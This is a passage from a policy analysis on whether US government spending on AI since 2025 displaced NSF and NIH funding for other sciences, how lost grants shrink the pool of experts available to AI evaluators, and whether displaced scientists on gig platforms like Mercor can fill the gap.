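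Even a complete record of new awards would not measure how many experts are working. A sociologist who won a four-year grant in 2024 still has money in 2027, however few awards SBE makes that year. But when that grant ends, the sociologist will be competing for one of the few awards still available.

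## Whether money for AI displaces money for other fields

The fall in social science awards supports the fourth premise only if NSF would have made those awards had the government wanted less money for AI. To show such crowding out, an analyst has to compare the actual budget with the one the same government would have adopted without its AI programmes, and nobody can observe that second budget.

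Suppose an agency cuts sociology funding from $20 million to $12 million in the same year that it spends more on AI. The $8 million may have gone to AI, but there are three other possible explanations. The agency's total budget may have fallen, so that sociology would have lost money even if AI spending had stayed the same. Officials may have disliked the sociology research and would have stopped funding it even if the money had to go to physics instead of AI. Or some sociologists may have described their existing work as AI research to win a grant, so the agency now counts the same work by the same people as AI spending.

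Cutting the AI budget would restore sociologists' funding only if spending on AI had displaced it. The most useful evidence of displacement is a record of officials moving a specific sum from another field to AI. Timing also helps, because an AI programme can't have caused a cut that officials made before anyone planned the programme.

### The money NSF held back

NSF finished fiscal 2026 with more than $1 billion unspent, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). It committed $6.4 billion to research, down from $8.3 billion the year before, although Congress had cut its budget by only about 3%. The New York Times put the amount held back at $1.4 billion, while the White House, in an August budget document, expected NSF to carry $1.7 billion into the next year.

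Nature reported that about $1 billion of this was for the Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House science office. NSF has not said so directly, but a spokesperson told the Times that it had carried the money over "to invest in agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives".

The money NSF held back is the best evidence of displacement so far, because it is an identifiable sum that the agency would normally have spent on grants. NSF's research spending fell by $1.9 billion from 2025 to 2026. Releasing the money would have offset between about half of that fall (if the sum was $1 billion) and about nine tenths of it (if it was $1.7 billion).

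But the Challenges are not necessarily about AI. Brian Stone, who has been running NSF in the absence of a director, describes them in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) as "thesis-driven bets" that the agency would announce over the following weeks and months. Neither his description nor the press reports about the withheld money give AI's share. If AI received a fifth of the $1 billion, that would account for between 10% and 18% of the fall in NSF's research spending. If it received all of it, the figure would be between 53% and 89%. This range is too wide to tell yet whether the $1 billion supports the fourth premise.

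NSF also has two years to spend its research appropriation, and Quinn notes that it did not have to return the unspent part to the Treasury in 2026. A chemist who didn't get a grant in 2026 could still receive some of that money in 2027, perhaps through one of the Challenges. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that the delay still means fewer scientists doing less science.

NIH answers to the same White House, with its interest in AI, but it spent its entire budget of around $34 billion for outside research. Noam Ross, another co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the difference between agencies showed how much the restrictions and directions Congress writes into appropriations bills matter. If Ross is right, White House priorities displace other research only where the law lets officials move the money.

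### X-Labs

NSF announced a second new programme, X-Labs, in May 2026. It will spend $1.5 billion over about ten years on independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, paying them as they reach agreed milestones. Congress had included no money for it in the 2026 budget, so NSF had to find the first payments elsewhere.

In June, officials cut the budgets of hundreds of NSF's basic science programmes for the rest of the fiscal year, according to the geoscience magazine Eos (van Deelen, 2026). The biology directorate lost $200 million, and one unit in the mathematics and physical sciences directorate lost $78 million of its $260 million budget (30%). In a memo obtained by the journal Science, programme managers in that unit were told to "pull back any award recommendations in the queue".

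Those withdrawn recommendations are better evidence of what would otherwise have happened than a count of awards. Programme managers had already chosen the projects, so most of the scientists would probably have received their grants. It is less clear what replaced those grants, though unnamed sources told *Science* they suspected the cuts were meant to free money for X-Labs.

X-Labs will cost an average of $150 million a year, while the two cuts came to $278 million in a single year. The programme could therefore explain both cuts only if NSF spent much of the programme's money early. That is possible, because ExecutiveGov reports that a selected team could receive up to $50 million a year after a planning stage. But the money NSF held back for the Grand Research Challenges could also have come from the June cuts.

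AI appears to be a fairly small part of X-Labs. NSF chose five topics for 2026, and only one, "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems", has AI in its title. The other four are quantum systems, scientific instruments, computing at the limits of physics, and "From Sequence to Function", though the instruments topic includes imaging that relies on AI. If the five topics received equal amounts, the AI topic would get $30 million a year, about 0.3% of NSF's 2026 appropriation.

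### The White House report and memorandum

On 21 July 2026, Michael Kratsios published a plan for changing how the government funds science, along with instructions to agencies that he wrote with Russell Vought, the White House budget director. The plan directs funds toward AI, as Eos reported, but it also has other priorities and lists at least one of them before AI.

Kratsios (2026), writing in *Science*, sets four goals, the last of which is to prepare research for the "AI revolution." Kratsios and Vought's *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), which gives the instructions for the fiscal 2028 budget, lists nine priorities. The first is to move money toward basic research, the physical sciences and engineering, and the third is to apply AI and other new technologies to research. AI was more prominent a year earlier, when it and quantum computing topped the list for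 fiscal 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

In the memorandum, Kratsios and Vought are open about wanting some fields to gain at the expense of others. They encourage agencies to increase both the amount and the share of money for the physical sciences, computer science, engineering and mathematics, within the budgets they are given. They complain that the growth in non-defence research has gone largely to the life sciences, and ask agencies to favour basic biology over the life sciences more broadly. If agencies comply, money could move from medical research to physics without any of it going to AI.

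The effects on AI evaluation would differ by field. The memorandum lists chemistry and microbiology among the basic research to prioritise. It has no heading for the social sciences, although it includes the neuroscience of thought and behaviour. As in New Zealand, the policy could therefore help tests of AI's dangerous abilities while weakening studies of its effects on society.

Neither document could have caused NSF to make so few social science awards in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, because Kratsios published both after those nine months. At most, they record priorities that officials were already following.

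### Cuts with other causes

In April 2025, NSF announced that it was ending grants that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity or misinformation. It terminated more than 1,500 grants that spring. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, initiated terminations across the agency. The records also indicate that the White House flagged awards to cut.

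Supporters and critics of the cuts disagree about whether they were justified, but both explain them without reference to AI. In *Gravy Train Ends*, a column in the conservative Daily Signal, Stepman (2026) welcomes the fall in diversity-related grants as the end of harmful and often illegal policies. In *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding*, Grawert (2026) blames arbitrary cuts and attacks on the agencies' independence.

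The misinformation grants are especially relevant to AI evaluation because people who study how false claims spread are well placed to study persuasion by chatbots. NSF said it ended this work because it would not support research against misinformation if someone could use that research to restrict constitutionally protected speech.

Political opposition to NSF's social science also long predates the current interest in AI. In 2013, Congress barred the agency from funding political science unless its director certified that a project served national security or the economy. Two years later, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have cut SBE's authorised funding by nearly half. This history makes it more likely that the administration would have targeted social science even without an AI programme to pay for.

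Cutting SBE would also free up relatively little money. It normally spends roughly $300 million a year, so closing it completely would supply less than a third of what NSF held back in 2026. An agency that only needed money could have saved more by cutting its larger directorates. But the number of awards fell most in social science and science education, where many projects dealt with subjects the administration opposed.

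Some virologists lost funding because of safety concerns. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. That summer NIH moved to suspend dozens of projects. Supporters of the policy argue that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, a concern that would apply however much the government spent on AI. Two months before the order, NIH had closed its nine antiviral research centres, citing the end of the Covid-19 pandemic. These decisions could still affect AI evaluation, because evaluators might most want to consult people who have worked with dangerous viruses, and there are few of them.

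Computing also lost awards, as did some AI researchers. An AI researcher at the University of North Carolina said that many professors who depend on NSF had recruited nobody the previous year (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). This is one person's account, but it is more consistent with a general cut than with a shift of money from other fields to academic AI research.

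### The government's defence

Kratsios argues that the old system was failing. He says important discoveries have become less frequent even though research spending has grown, and scientists often spend half their time on paperwork. Review panels tend to choose proposals that everyone can accept, which works against unusual ideas. He adds that companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and universities combined. He therefore wants public money to support a wider range of organisations and kinds of grant.

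NSF makes a similar case. Stone writes that the agency is "redoubling" its commitment to basic research and that new organisations such as X-Labs will add to university laboratories without replacing them. In its August competitions for basic research, which are separate from X-Labs, researchers can request up to five years of support so that they spend less time applying for grants.

This defence partly answers critics who rely on award counts. A five-year grant and a one-year grant each count as one award, so a move to longer grants could reduce the number of awards without reducing research. In fiscal 2026 NSF made 28% fewer awards than the year before, but its research spending also fell by 23%, which longer or larger grants can't explain.

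House Republicans' claim in June that the total funding NSF had issued was in line with earlier years has not held up either, though the agency's appropriation had barely changed. Democrats on the same committee had pressed officials about whether the Grand Research Challenges were slowing down grants, according to Zhang. When lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants, he said he wasn't aware of the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded, Scientific American reported.

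The government's main argument is that X-Labs and the Challenges are a better use of the NSF budget than ordinary grants, which draw on the same money. This could be true even if particular chemists and biologists lost grants as a result.

### Fixed budgets and new money

When an agency's budget is fixed, every extra dollar for AI means a dollar less for something else. NSF has been close to this position for years. Widder describes two decades in which Congress kept adding duties while the agency's appropriations stayed flat. But if Congress increases the agency's budget to pay for an AI programme, other fields can keep what they had.

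Whether AI funding displaces other research therefore depends on where the money comes from. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for the Genesis Mission. Congress funds that department and NSF through different appropriations bills, so cancelling the offer would not have sent the money to sociologists. The $5 billion pledge for AI in science, by contrast, is due to come out of existing budgets. It would displace other work unless the agencies count toward it AI projects they were already going to fund.

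Even with a fixed budget, how much AI funding displaces other fields depends on what AI would otherwise have received. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF from its 2024 level of about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion while raising AI funding from $636 million to $655 million. Keeping AI at $636 million would have left $19 million more for other fields, less than half of 1% of their proposed loss. Cutting AI by the same proportion as the whole agency would have reduced it to about $270 million and left other fields about $380 million more, or 7% of their loss. By either comparison, most of the proposed loss came from the general cut.

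Displacement would do less lasting harm if scientists could easily move to a newly funded subject and back again. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers compared the text of NIH invitations for proposals on topics the agency had chosen with scientists' earlier work, to see how far scientists would move for a larger grant. He found that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of expected funding.

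This suggests that new AI money will go mostly to people who already work on something close to AI, that few sociologists will retrain to get it, and that a virologist with other funding is unlikely to give up viruses just because AI grants are available. In support of the government's case, Myers also found that targeted funding attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. However, the study is about biomedical research before chatbots, and AI tools may since have made it easier to adopt a new method.

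### AI money inside other fields

A scientist can also use AI money without changing fields. Kratsios and Vought write that the Genesis Mission should not be "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". They are worried about public money replacing private money, the more traditional meaning of crowding out in economics. They propose spending the public money on applying AI to other sciences.

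The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 challenges. One is to detect biological threats early and trace their origin, and work on it could support the kind of biologists AI evaluators need. Another is to find the causes of chronic disease, partly by having automated laboratories test large numbers of chemicals. None of the 33 titles mentions a social science, although the challenge on veterans' health includes predicting homelessness and suicide.

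This is a good reason not to treat every dollar for AI as a loss for chemistry and biology. But as with NIH's AI projects, the money may support different skills from the grants it replaces. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that Energy Department and NSF funding serve different purposes and that the country needs both.

Some of this growth could also be relabelling. NSF's August competitions particularly emphasized projects that use AI, advanced computing and automation, so a chemist has a reason to mention AI even if it is a minor part of the work. Kratsios and Vought seem aware of the risk, since they tell agencies to avoid projects that use AI "without clear justification".

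*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited AI models. About 64% only referred to a model, 20% used one without changing it, and 16% modified one or built on it. Counting every paper that cites a model as AI research would therefore misclassify most of them.

Papers with public funding were more likely to engage with AI than papers with no identified funding. This doesn't show that grants pushed scientists toward AI, because scientists who wanted to use it may have been better at winning grants. The comparison group also included papers that hadn't named their funders. To measure how much existing work was relabelled as AI, a researcher would need to follow the same laboratories over time and check whether their staff and experiments changed along with their proposals.

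### Which losses AI explains

The table sorts the American losses by whether a government with less interest in AI would probably have avoided them.

| Loss | Did AI priorities cause it? | Main reason for this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that agencies give up to fund the $5 billion pledge | Yes, if the agencies carry it out with new AI projects | The money comes from existing budgets while the total falls |
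| Grants displaced by the AI topic in X-Labs | Yes, but the sum is small | Congress provided no separate money for X-Labs |
| Diversity and misinformation grants terminated in 2025 | No | NSF objected to the subjects |
| Gain-of-function projects and antiviral centres | No | Officials cited safety and the end of the pandemic |
| Most of the fall in social science awards | Probably not | Political opposition is older, and SBE is too small to supply much money |
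| The $1 billion or more that NSF held back | Not yet known | AI's share of the Grand Research Challenges is unclear |
| The June 2026 cuts in biology and the physical sciences | Not yet known | Officials may have wanted the money for X-Labs, the Challenges or both |

The answer for social science is the least certain of the "no" answers. A government that needs money for AI may take it first from fields it already dislikes. In that case, the need for AI funding would help explain how much was cut, even if politics determined which fields lost money. But this explanation would be more convincing if AI awards had visibly grown as social science awards disappeared.

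So the fourth premise poorly explains the losses up to 2026, but it is more plausible as a forecast. NSF has until the end of September 2027 to commit the money it carried over. Once it does, anyone with access to the award records can check how much went to AI and whether the chemists and biologists who missed out in 2026 received any of it.

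## How lost funding becomes lost expertise

The fifth premise, that lost funding shrinks the pool of experts, depends on what happens in a laboratory after its grant ends. Some of the effects take more than ten years to appear.

The pool of experts grows when people finish training and shrinks when they retire, emigrate or spend so long in unrelated work that their skills go out of date. A virologist who leaves a university for a vaccine company is still in the pool.

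### From a missing grant to a missing expert

People on short contracts usually leave first. When a grant runs out, the professor often still has a university salary, but the postdocs and technicians may not. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, interviewed six laboratory heads whose NIH funding had lapsed. One had lost a technician who took another job before the renewed grant arrived. Another had to warn staff six months ahead if their funding wasn't secure, which gave them a reason to look for work while the laboratory still had money.

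A doctorate takes five to six years on average, and a department that admits a student promises support for most of that time. Miller and Smith report in an AAU article, *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, that some universities now let departments admit only students whose funding they can already identify. Students who have lost their grants are also taking longer to finish, and universities support them with money that would have gone to new students.

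Hands-on skills are at risk once the junior staff have gone. New students need to watch someone do the work, and many professors have done little laboratory work for years. If the laboratory closes, its papers remain available, but nobody is left to show a beginner what healthy cells look like or why a procedure keeps failing.

| What changes | When it usually happens |
|---|---|
| Postdocs and technicians leave | Within months, sometimes before the money runs out |
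| The department admits fewer doctoral students | At the next admissions round |
| The total number of doctoral students falls | One or two years after admissions fall |
| Fewer people finish doctorates | Five to six years after admissions fall |
| Fewer people become established researchers | Ten years or more after admissions fall |

The figure for the delay before total enrolment falls comes from CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers university computing departments. The last delay, between earning a doctorate and heading a laboratory, is the hardest to estimate. NIH (2026) counts scientists as "early stage" for up to ten years after their final degree if they haven't yet won a substantial grant. If a university turns away a student in 2026, the result could therefore be one fewer new doctorate in 2032 and one fewer new head of a laboratory as late as 2042.

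### A simple model of the expert pool

A short formula shows how these changes add up:

N(next year) = (1 − d)N + T

N is the number of people in the pool, d is the share who leave each year, and T is the number who finish training and join each year. The pool stays the same size when T equals d times N, because the newcomers then replace the people who leave.

Suppose a field has 2,000 experts, and each year 5% leave and 100 people join, so the pool stays the same size. If training then falls by half, to 50 people a year, the pool shrinks to 1,950 after one year, 1,774 after five and 1,599 after ten. It would eventually settle at 1,000, where 50 people leave and 50 join each year.

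A burst of exits follows a different pattern from a fall in training. The table compares the two, using a single year in which 226 extra people leave. This shrinks the pool by as much as five years of halved training. All the figures are invented.

| | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training falls from 100 to 50 a year | 2,000 | 1,774 | 1,599 |
| 226 extra people leave, training stays at 100 | 1,774 | 1,825 | 1,865 |

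The burst is much easier to notice, and restored funding can reverse part of it quickly. If half of the 226 are willing to come back, new funding could bring back 113 trained people within about a year. The rest take far longer to replace, because training at the old rate closes only 5% of the remaining gap each year.

If the pool is shrinking because fewer people are being trained, restoring funding does nothing to enlarge it at first. If universities reopened all their student places when the pool had shrunk to 1,774, the new students would need about six years to finish. In the meantime, only 50 people a year would graduate from the smaller classes already enrolled, and the pool would keep shrinking to about 1,569 before it began to recover.

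The formula leaves out experience and the effect of pool size on training, both of which matter to evaluators. It counts a new graduate and a virologist with 30 years' experience as one person each. The people in the pool also train its new members, so a smaller pool can mean less training. Losing a few teachers makes little difference in a field of 2,000, but closing one laboratory in a specialty with only three could cut training by a third.

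### What happens when a grant is late

The study by Tham and colleagues is good evidence on exits because it follows people after they leave the laboratory. It covers NIH's main research grant, which usually lasts four or five years before a scientist has to apply for renewal. The researchers looked only at renewed grants and compared laboratories whose money arrived more than 30 days late with those that had no such gap. About a fifth of the grants had a gap, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or more.

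University payroll records identified the people in each laboratory, and tax records showed where they worked afterwards. The sample included about 4,200 people in laboratories with one major NIH grant and 13,500 in laboratories with several. Before the grants expired, careers had developed similarly in laboratories that later had a funding gap and those that didn't, which makes it more likely that the gap caused the later differences.

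In laboratories with a single grant, a funding gap raised the share of people with no earnings in the United States by 3 percentage points over the next five years, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 5.3 points. At 3 points, a laboratory of eight would have about one extra departure for every four gaps (8 × 0.03 = 0.24). The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs, but there was no clear effect for faculty. There was also no clear effect in laboratories with several grants, presumably because the professor could pay people from another grant.

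About half of these extra people, and about 70% of the graduate students and postdocs among them, were missing from the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country. Most of the people who left US employment also published less biomedical research, which suggests that many had left science. However, someone working for a foreign drug company might publish nothing and keep all their skills.

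People in the affected laboratories were at first 5 percentage points less likely than people in other laboratories to work at an American university, but the difference disappeared after two years because people in the other laboratories were leaving too. Students and postdocs usually move on, so for many of them the funding gap only made them leave sooner. Those who kept working in the United States still earned about 20% less than they otherwise would have.

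These results suggest that a late grant causes real but fairly small losses. If all 2,000 experts in the invented field worked in single-grant laboratories and every grant was late, a 3-percentage-point effect would remove 60 of them, far fewer than the 226 in the example. The losses since 2025 could be worse, because NIH eventually paid every grant in the study, whereas a scientist whose grant is terminated may have no funding to wait for. One laboratory head also told the researchers that good people "get picked up by other labs", which is less likely when many laboratories lose money in the same year. But gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so it would be a mistake to multiply the effect by the length of a disruption.

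### What happens when a whole programme is cut

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied larger cuts that affected everyone in a narrow field. They found 61 federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people at 22 universities who had depended on these programmes with 16,700 people whose programmes had never had such a cut.

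These cuts resemble the displacement that worries critics of AI spending. According to the interviews and case studies, the cuts typically happened because an agency decided to spend more on one programme that year and took the money from others more or less arbitrarily.

On average, a programme lost about half its funding and recovered it within three years. The researchers' own funding fell by 14%, and they published about 15% fewer biomedical papers. Basic research fell more, by about 26%. Researchers whose last federal grant was at least two years old lost much more federal money than those with newer grants, because they were more likely to need a new grant while the programme was short of money.

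Scientists publishing less is weaker evidence for the fifth premise than scientists leaving science, because a biologist who publishes less may be just as able to check an answer key. But the study shows that restoring a programme's budget doesn't necessarily restore the work of the scientists who depended on it. Their funding stayed lower after the programme recovered, perhaps because a scientist who has lost staff and results is less likely to win the next grant.

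Some researchers found other money. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that receive any, which probably helps chemists and biologists more than sociologists. The cuts were temporary and hit one programme at a time, so the study can't show what happens when most of an agency's awards fall at the same time.

### Doctoral admissions since 2025

The number of students starting full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health at American universities fell by 9.9% in 2025, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). But the total number of doctoral students rose by 0.9% that year to about 315,100, the highest the survey has recorded, according to Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026).

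The two figures are related as in the formula. There were 274,601 full-time doctoral students in 2024 and 276,837 in 2025. Since 46,264 new students arrived, about 44,000 must have graduated, left or gone part-time. The smaller intake still exceeded that number, so the total grew. If the intake fell by another 15%, to about 39,000, the total would probably start to shrink.

A fall of that size is possible. Miller and Smith report that 55 major research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. That figure counts offers, not enrolled students. Some universities, such as the University of Arizona, say they kept their doctoral intake steady.

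Lost funding isn't the only reason fewer students are starting doctorates. *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (周, 2026), a Chinese news site's article on the same government survey, reports that the number of new doctoral students on temporary visas fell by 16.2% in 2025, compared with 4.4% for citizens and permanent residents. Visa holders account for about three quarters of the total decline. Applications from abroad then fell by 21% for 2026. A larger research budget would not by itself make visas easier to get.

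Money is a better explanation for the fall among Americans. Their applications for 2026 rose 3%, yet universities admitted fewer of them. At public universities in the AAU, domestic applications rose 2% while domestic admissions fell an average of 13%, according to the Arizona announcement. The difference between the two groups also matters to CAISSI, which employs only US citizens and so will recruit mostly from the group that has shrunk less.

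Computing, the field that trains AI researchers, is also taking in fewer doctoral students. CRA counted 2,982 new ones in 2025, down 12.8% from 3,419. In physics, AIP estimated a 7% to 9% fall in new graduate students in *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025). Over half of the physics programmes that had planned a smaller intake gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason. Physics is only a rough guide to chemistry, which can draw on more money from industry and NIH.

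In the life sciences, a department may admit students before they have found a laboratory to join. The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) surveyed 50 directors of neuroscience programmes and found that securing laboratories for new students was a major concern. Enrolment figures would not show this problem at first, because they include students without a suitable laboratory.

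Training in the social sciences was fairly steady before NSF's recent cuts. Social science dissertations fell by only 4.5% over the past decade, compared with 49% in the humanities, according to a study described in *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s in Last Decade* (Sanchez, 2026). The declines were larger in economics and political science, which supply much of the research on AI's effects on jobs and voters. Nearly all of the students who wrote these dissertations started before 2025, so the cuts can't explain the trend. Any effect of the cuts on dissertations would appear around 2030.

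### People leaving since 2025

The junior workforce was unusually large when the cuts began. American universities employed a record 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health in 2024, 6.1% more than the year before, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026). Some of the departures since then may only have reversed that growth.

Between February and August 2025, NIH terminated 2,291 grants and froze another 1,534, according to a *PNAS* study covered in CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*. The study found that the losses fell disproportionately on early-career researchers. These researchers are also less likely than senior colleagues to have a second grant or a permanent post to fall back on. The number of scientists leading NIH-funded projects also fell in 2025, according to a separate study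 covered in CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*.

The health news site STAT surveyed nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers. More than a quarter had laid off laboratory staff, and over 40% had cancelled planned projects (summarised in Almeida, 2026, *Survey*). These figures may overstate the loss of expertise, because researchers who dismissed staff may have been more inclined to respond, and some of those staff will have found similar work elsewhere. Two thirds of respondents said they now advise students to look for careers outside universities. If students follow that advice, the effect on training could outlast the funding problem.

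Evidence on emigration since 2025 is weaker. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey in which fewer young researchers than before planned a career in universities or in the United States. But people who plan to leave often stay. When researchers do move, the loss depends on which evaluator needs them. A virologist who takes a job in London is no longer available to an evaluator that requires American residence, but becomes easier for Britain's AI Security Institute to hire.

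### More graduate fellowships in biology

The share of NSF graduate fellowships going to AI and machine learning fell from about 6% in 2025 to 4% in 2026, even though their number rose by 17%, to 103. Biology fellowships rose from 214 to 486, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*, and engineering fellowships rose from 406 to 914. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that NSF is training AI researchers at biologists' expense.

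The increase in biology fellowships looks large partly because there were so few in 2025. NSF usually awards about 2,000 fellowships a year, and in the rest of the past decade biology received 21% to 27% of them, or roughly 420 to 540 a year. The 486 in 2026 returned biology to its normal number, but its share of the total was still below normal, at 19%.

A fellowship also may not add a scientist. It covers tuition and a $37,000 annual stipend for three years, a little over half of a typical doctorate, and someone else must pay for the rest. Many recipients would have started a doctorate anyway, and some already had. In those cases, the fellowship may free up a professor's grant to support another student, but only if the professor still has a grant. Even if all of the roughly 1,100 additional fellows in 2026 were extra students, they would make up for only about a fifth of the drop in new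 doctoral students in 2025.

The fellowships are only modestly good news for the biologists who can help evaluate AI, because few of the 486 fellows are likely to become virologists, who depend mainly on NIH funding.

### When evaluators would notice

The experts who will advise on a laboratory trial in 2027 mostly began their training before 2015, and the budgets of 2025 and 2026 can't undo that training. The supply of new doctorates should remain steady for several years because a record number of students are enrolled. The smaller class that entered in 2025 will mostly finish in 2030 or 2031. Until then, a general shortage of newly trained biologists would have to come from students dropping out or graduates leaving the field.

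Some kinds of evaluation could suffer sooner. Evaluators might notice the loss of postdocs and technicians within a year or two if they need someone to test a laboratory task or need virologists with current skills for a trial.

Studies of AI's effects on society can stop even faster, because a university team without a grant can't pay its participants. Losing the grant then weakens evaluation directly, no matter how many experts there are.

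For most fields, the measured declines are also much smaller than the halving of training in the example. If intake fell 10% in one year and 15% in the next, it would be about 24% below its 2024 level. If it stayed there, the hypothetical field of 2,000 experts would still have about 1,811 around 2041, after ten years of smaller graduating classes. Losing 9% of virologists over 15 years would have little effect on evaluators who need less than 1% of the profession's time.

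So the fifth premise is right about the direction of change, but the general decline is probably too small and slow to leave evaluators short of people in most fields. The risk is greater in narrow specialties, where a shortage takes years to correct. If an evaluator notices in 2031 that too few people are learning to work with some family of viruses, students admitted in response would finish their doctorates in about 2037, if a laboratory still exists to train them.

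## Whether displaced scientists or AI systems can fill the gap

An evaluator may find it easier to hire a virologist whose grant has ended than one with a busy laboratory. An AI system may also be able to do part of the work the evaluator would hire a virologist to do. If either is true, the sixth premise, that nothing else fills the gap, is at least partly wrong.

### Scientists on expert-labour platforms

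Scientists who lose research jobs can find paid work on AI through expert-labour platforms, which hire specialists by the task to produce or check data for AI developers. Mercor, one of the largest, paid its contractors over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

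Advertised rates for rare knowledge are high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports rates of $400 an hour for lawyers and $170 for experts in condensed-matter physics. But Mercor's $4 million averages about $133 a day per contractor, less than one hour's pay at the physics rate. Most contractors must therefore be working short hours, earning lower rates, or both.

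According to Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, applicants send a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid test. Those accepted work from home for 10 to 20 hours a week at $50 to $60 an hour. The rate is good compared with the roughly $30 an hour that a postdoc earns on NIH's standard pay, but the contractors are self-employed and projects can end early. An evaluator would also need to check applicants more carefully, since a three-minute interview can't establish whether someone has grown a virus.

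Mercor's contractors have to install time-tracking software. Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* reports that the company has caught some of them using AI to rate AI output. An evaluator who hired such a contractor would get another model's judgement instead of the specialist judgement they paid for. Tangermann also reports that Mercor dropped thousands of workers in 2025, then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

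For *How Silicon Valley Is Turning Scientists Into Exploited Gig Workers*, Chitkara interviewed researchers who said they had turned to the platforms because federal cuts made it harder to find work in their fields. One, a doctoral student in mathematics, solved competition problems for about $90 an hour. The company paid for at most two and a half hours per problem and nothing for a wrong answer, so a problem that took five hours would earn the student about $45 an hour if the answer was correct.

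Chitkara's article is openly hostile to the industry, and a few interviews can't show how many contractors are displaced scientists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists recent graduates with advanced degrees alongside laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people earning extra money outside a full-time job.

The platforms make specialists fairly easy to find, though, for an evaluator with money. By the earlier estimate, building ten virology tests a year would take roughly 12,000 hours of virologists' time. At $170 an hour, this would cost about $2 million, which is half of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day and a fifth of CAISI's annual appropriation.

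### Training data and evaluation

A biologist on a platform might write a difficult question, an ideal answer and a list of marking criteria. A developer can train a model on this material, which should make the model better at biology but spoils the question as a test. Or the developer can keep the material out of training and use it in a benchmark. The biologist may not know which will happen. Mercor blurs the two uses in its advertisement for generalists, asking for "evaluation materials to train advanced language models".

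Some of the work is clearly evaluation. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, a copy of a Mercor listing, offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing benchmarks based on real mineral exploration data. Much more of this work may remain, since Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts only 15 of 60 science occupations as covered by benchmarks. But Mercor sells such work, and its count leaves out private tests and tests that models have already mastered.

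The platforms' growth is therefore a poor measure of how much evaluation displaced scientists do. Part of the $4 million a day pays for making models more capable, which gives evaluators more to check. Even a well-made benchmark is not an independent assessment if the developer commissions it and decides whether anyone sees the results.

### How long displaced scientists stay useful

A virologist who has left the laboratory can probably check an answer key for years, as long as they keep up with new research. Hands-on skill is more of a concern. Someone who grew cells for a decade may need only a little practice to do it again, but may not know the equipment and methods laboratories have adopted since. It is unclear how quickly such skills fade, and the rate probably varies by technique.

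The Transmitter's *Securing the academic pipeline amid uncertain US funding climate* gives two encouraging examples. One scientist works half time on a laboratory's projects, and another manages data science at a consulting firm and still publishes a lead-author paper every year. The head of their laboratory thinks both would be strong candidates if they wanted to return to academia. But much of their work is data analysis and writing, which people can keep up with just a laptop, so their experience is weaker evidence about scientists whom evaluators need for their skill in handling viruses.

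Displaced scientists also become unavailable as they settle into new careers. Suppose 200 virologists lose their jobs in one year. If a third of those still available drop out each year because they find full-time work, move abroad or lose touch with the field, 133 will be left after one year, 59 after three and 26 after five. The one-third rate is a guess, but the supply is temporary at any steady rate of loss.

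Some displaced scientists may emigrate quickly. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs early in 2025. The share who expected to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than it had been six months earlier.

A bigger problem is timing. The number of new doctorates should hold up until about 2030, so displaced scientists are most plentiful while evaluators still have many other people to ask. By the time smaller classes graduate, most people who lost their positions in 2025 or 2026 will have been out of research for about five years. They could help sooner in a narrow specialty that has already lost its laboratories.

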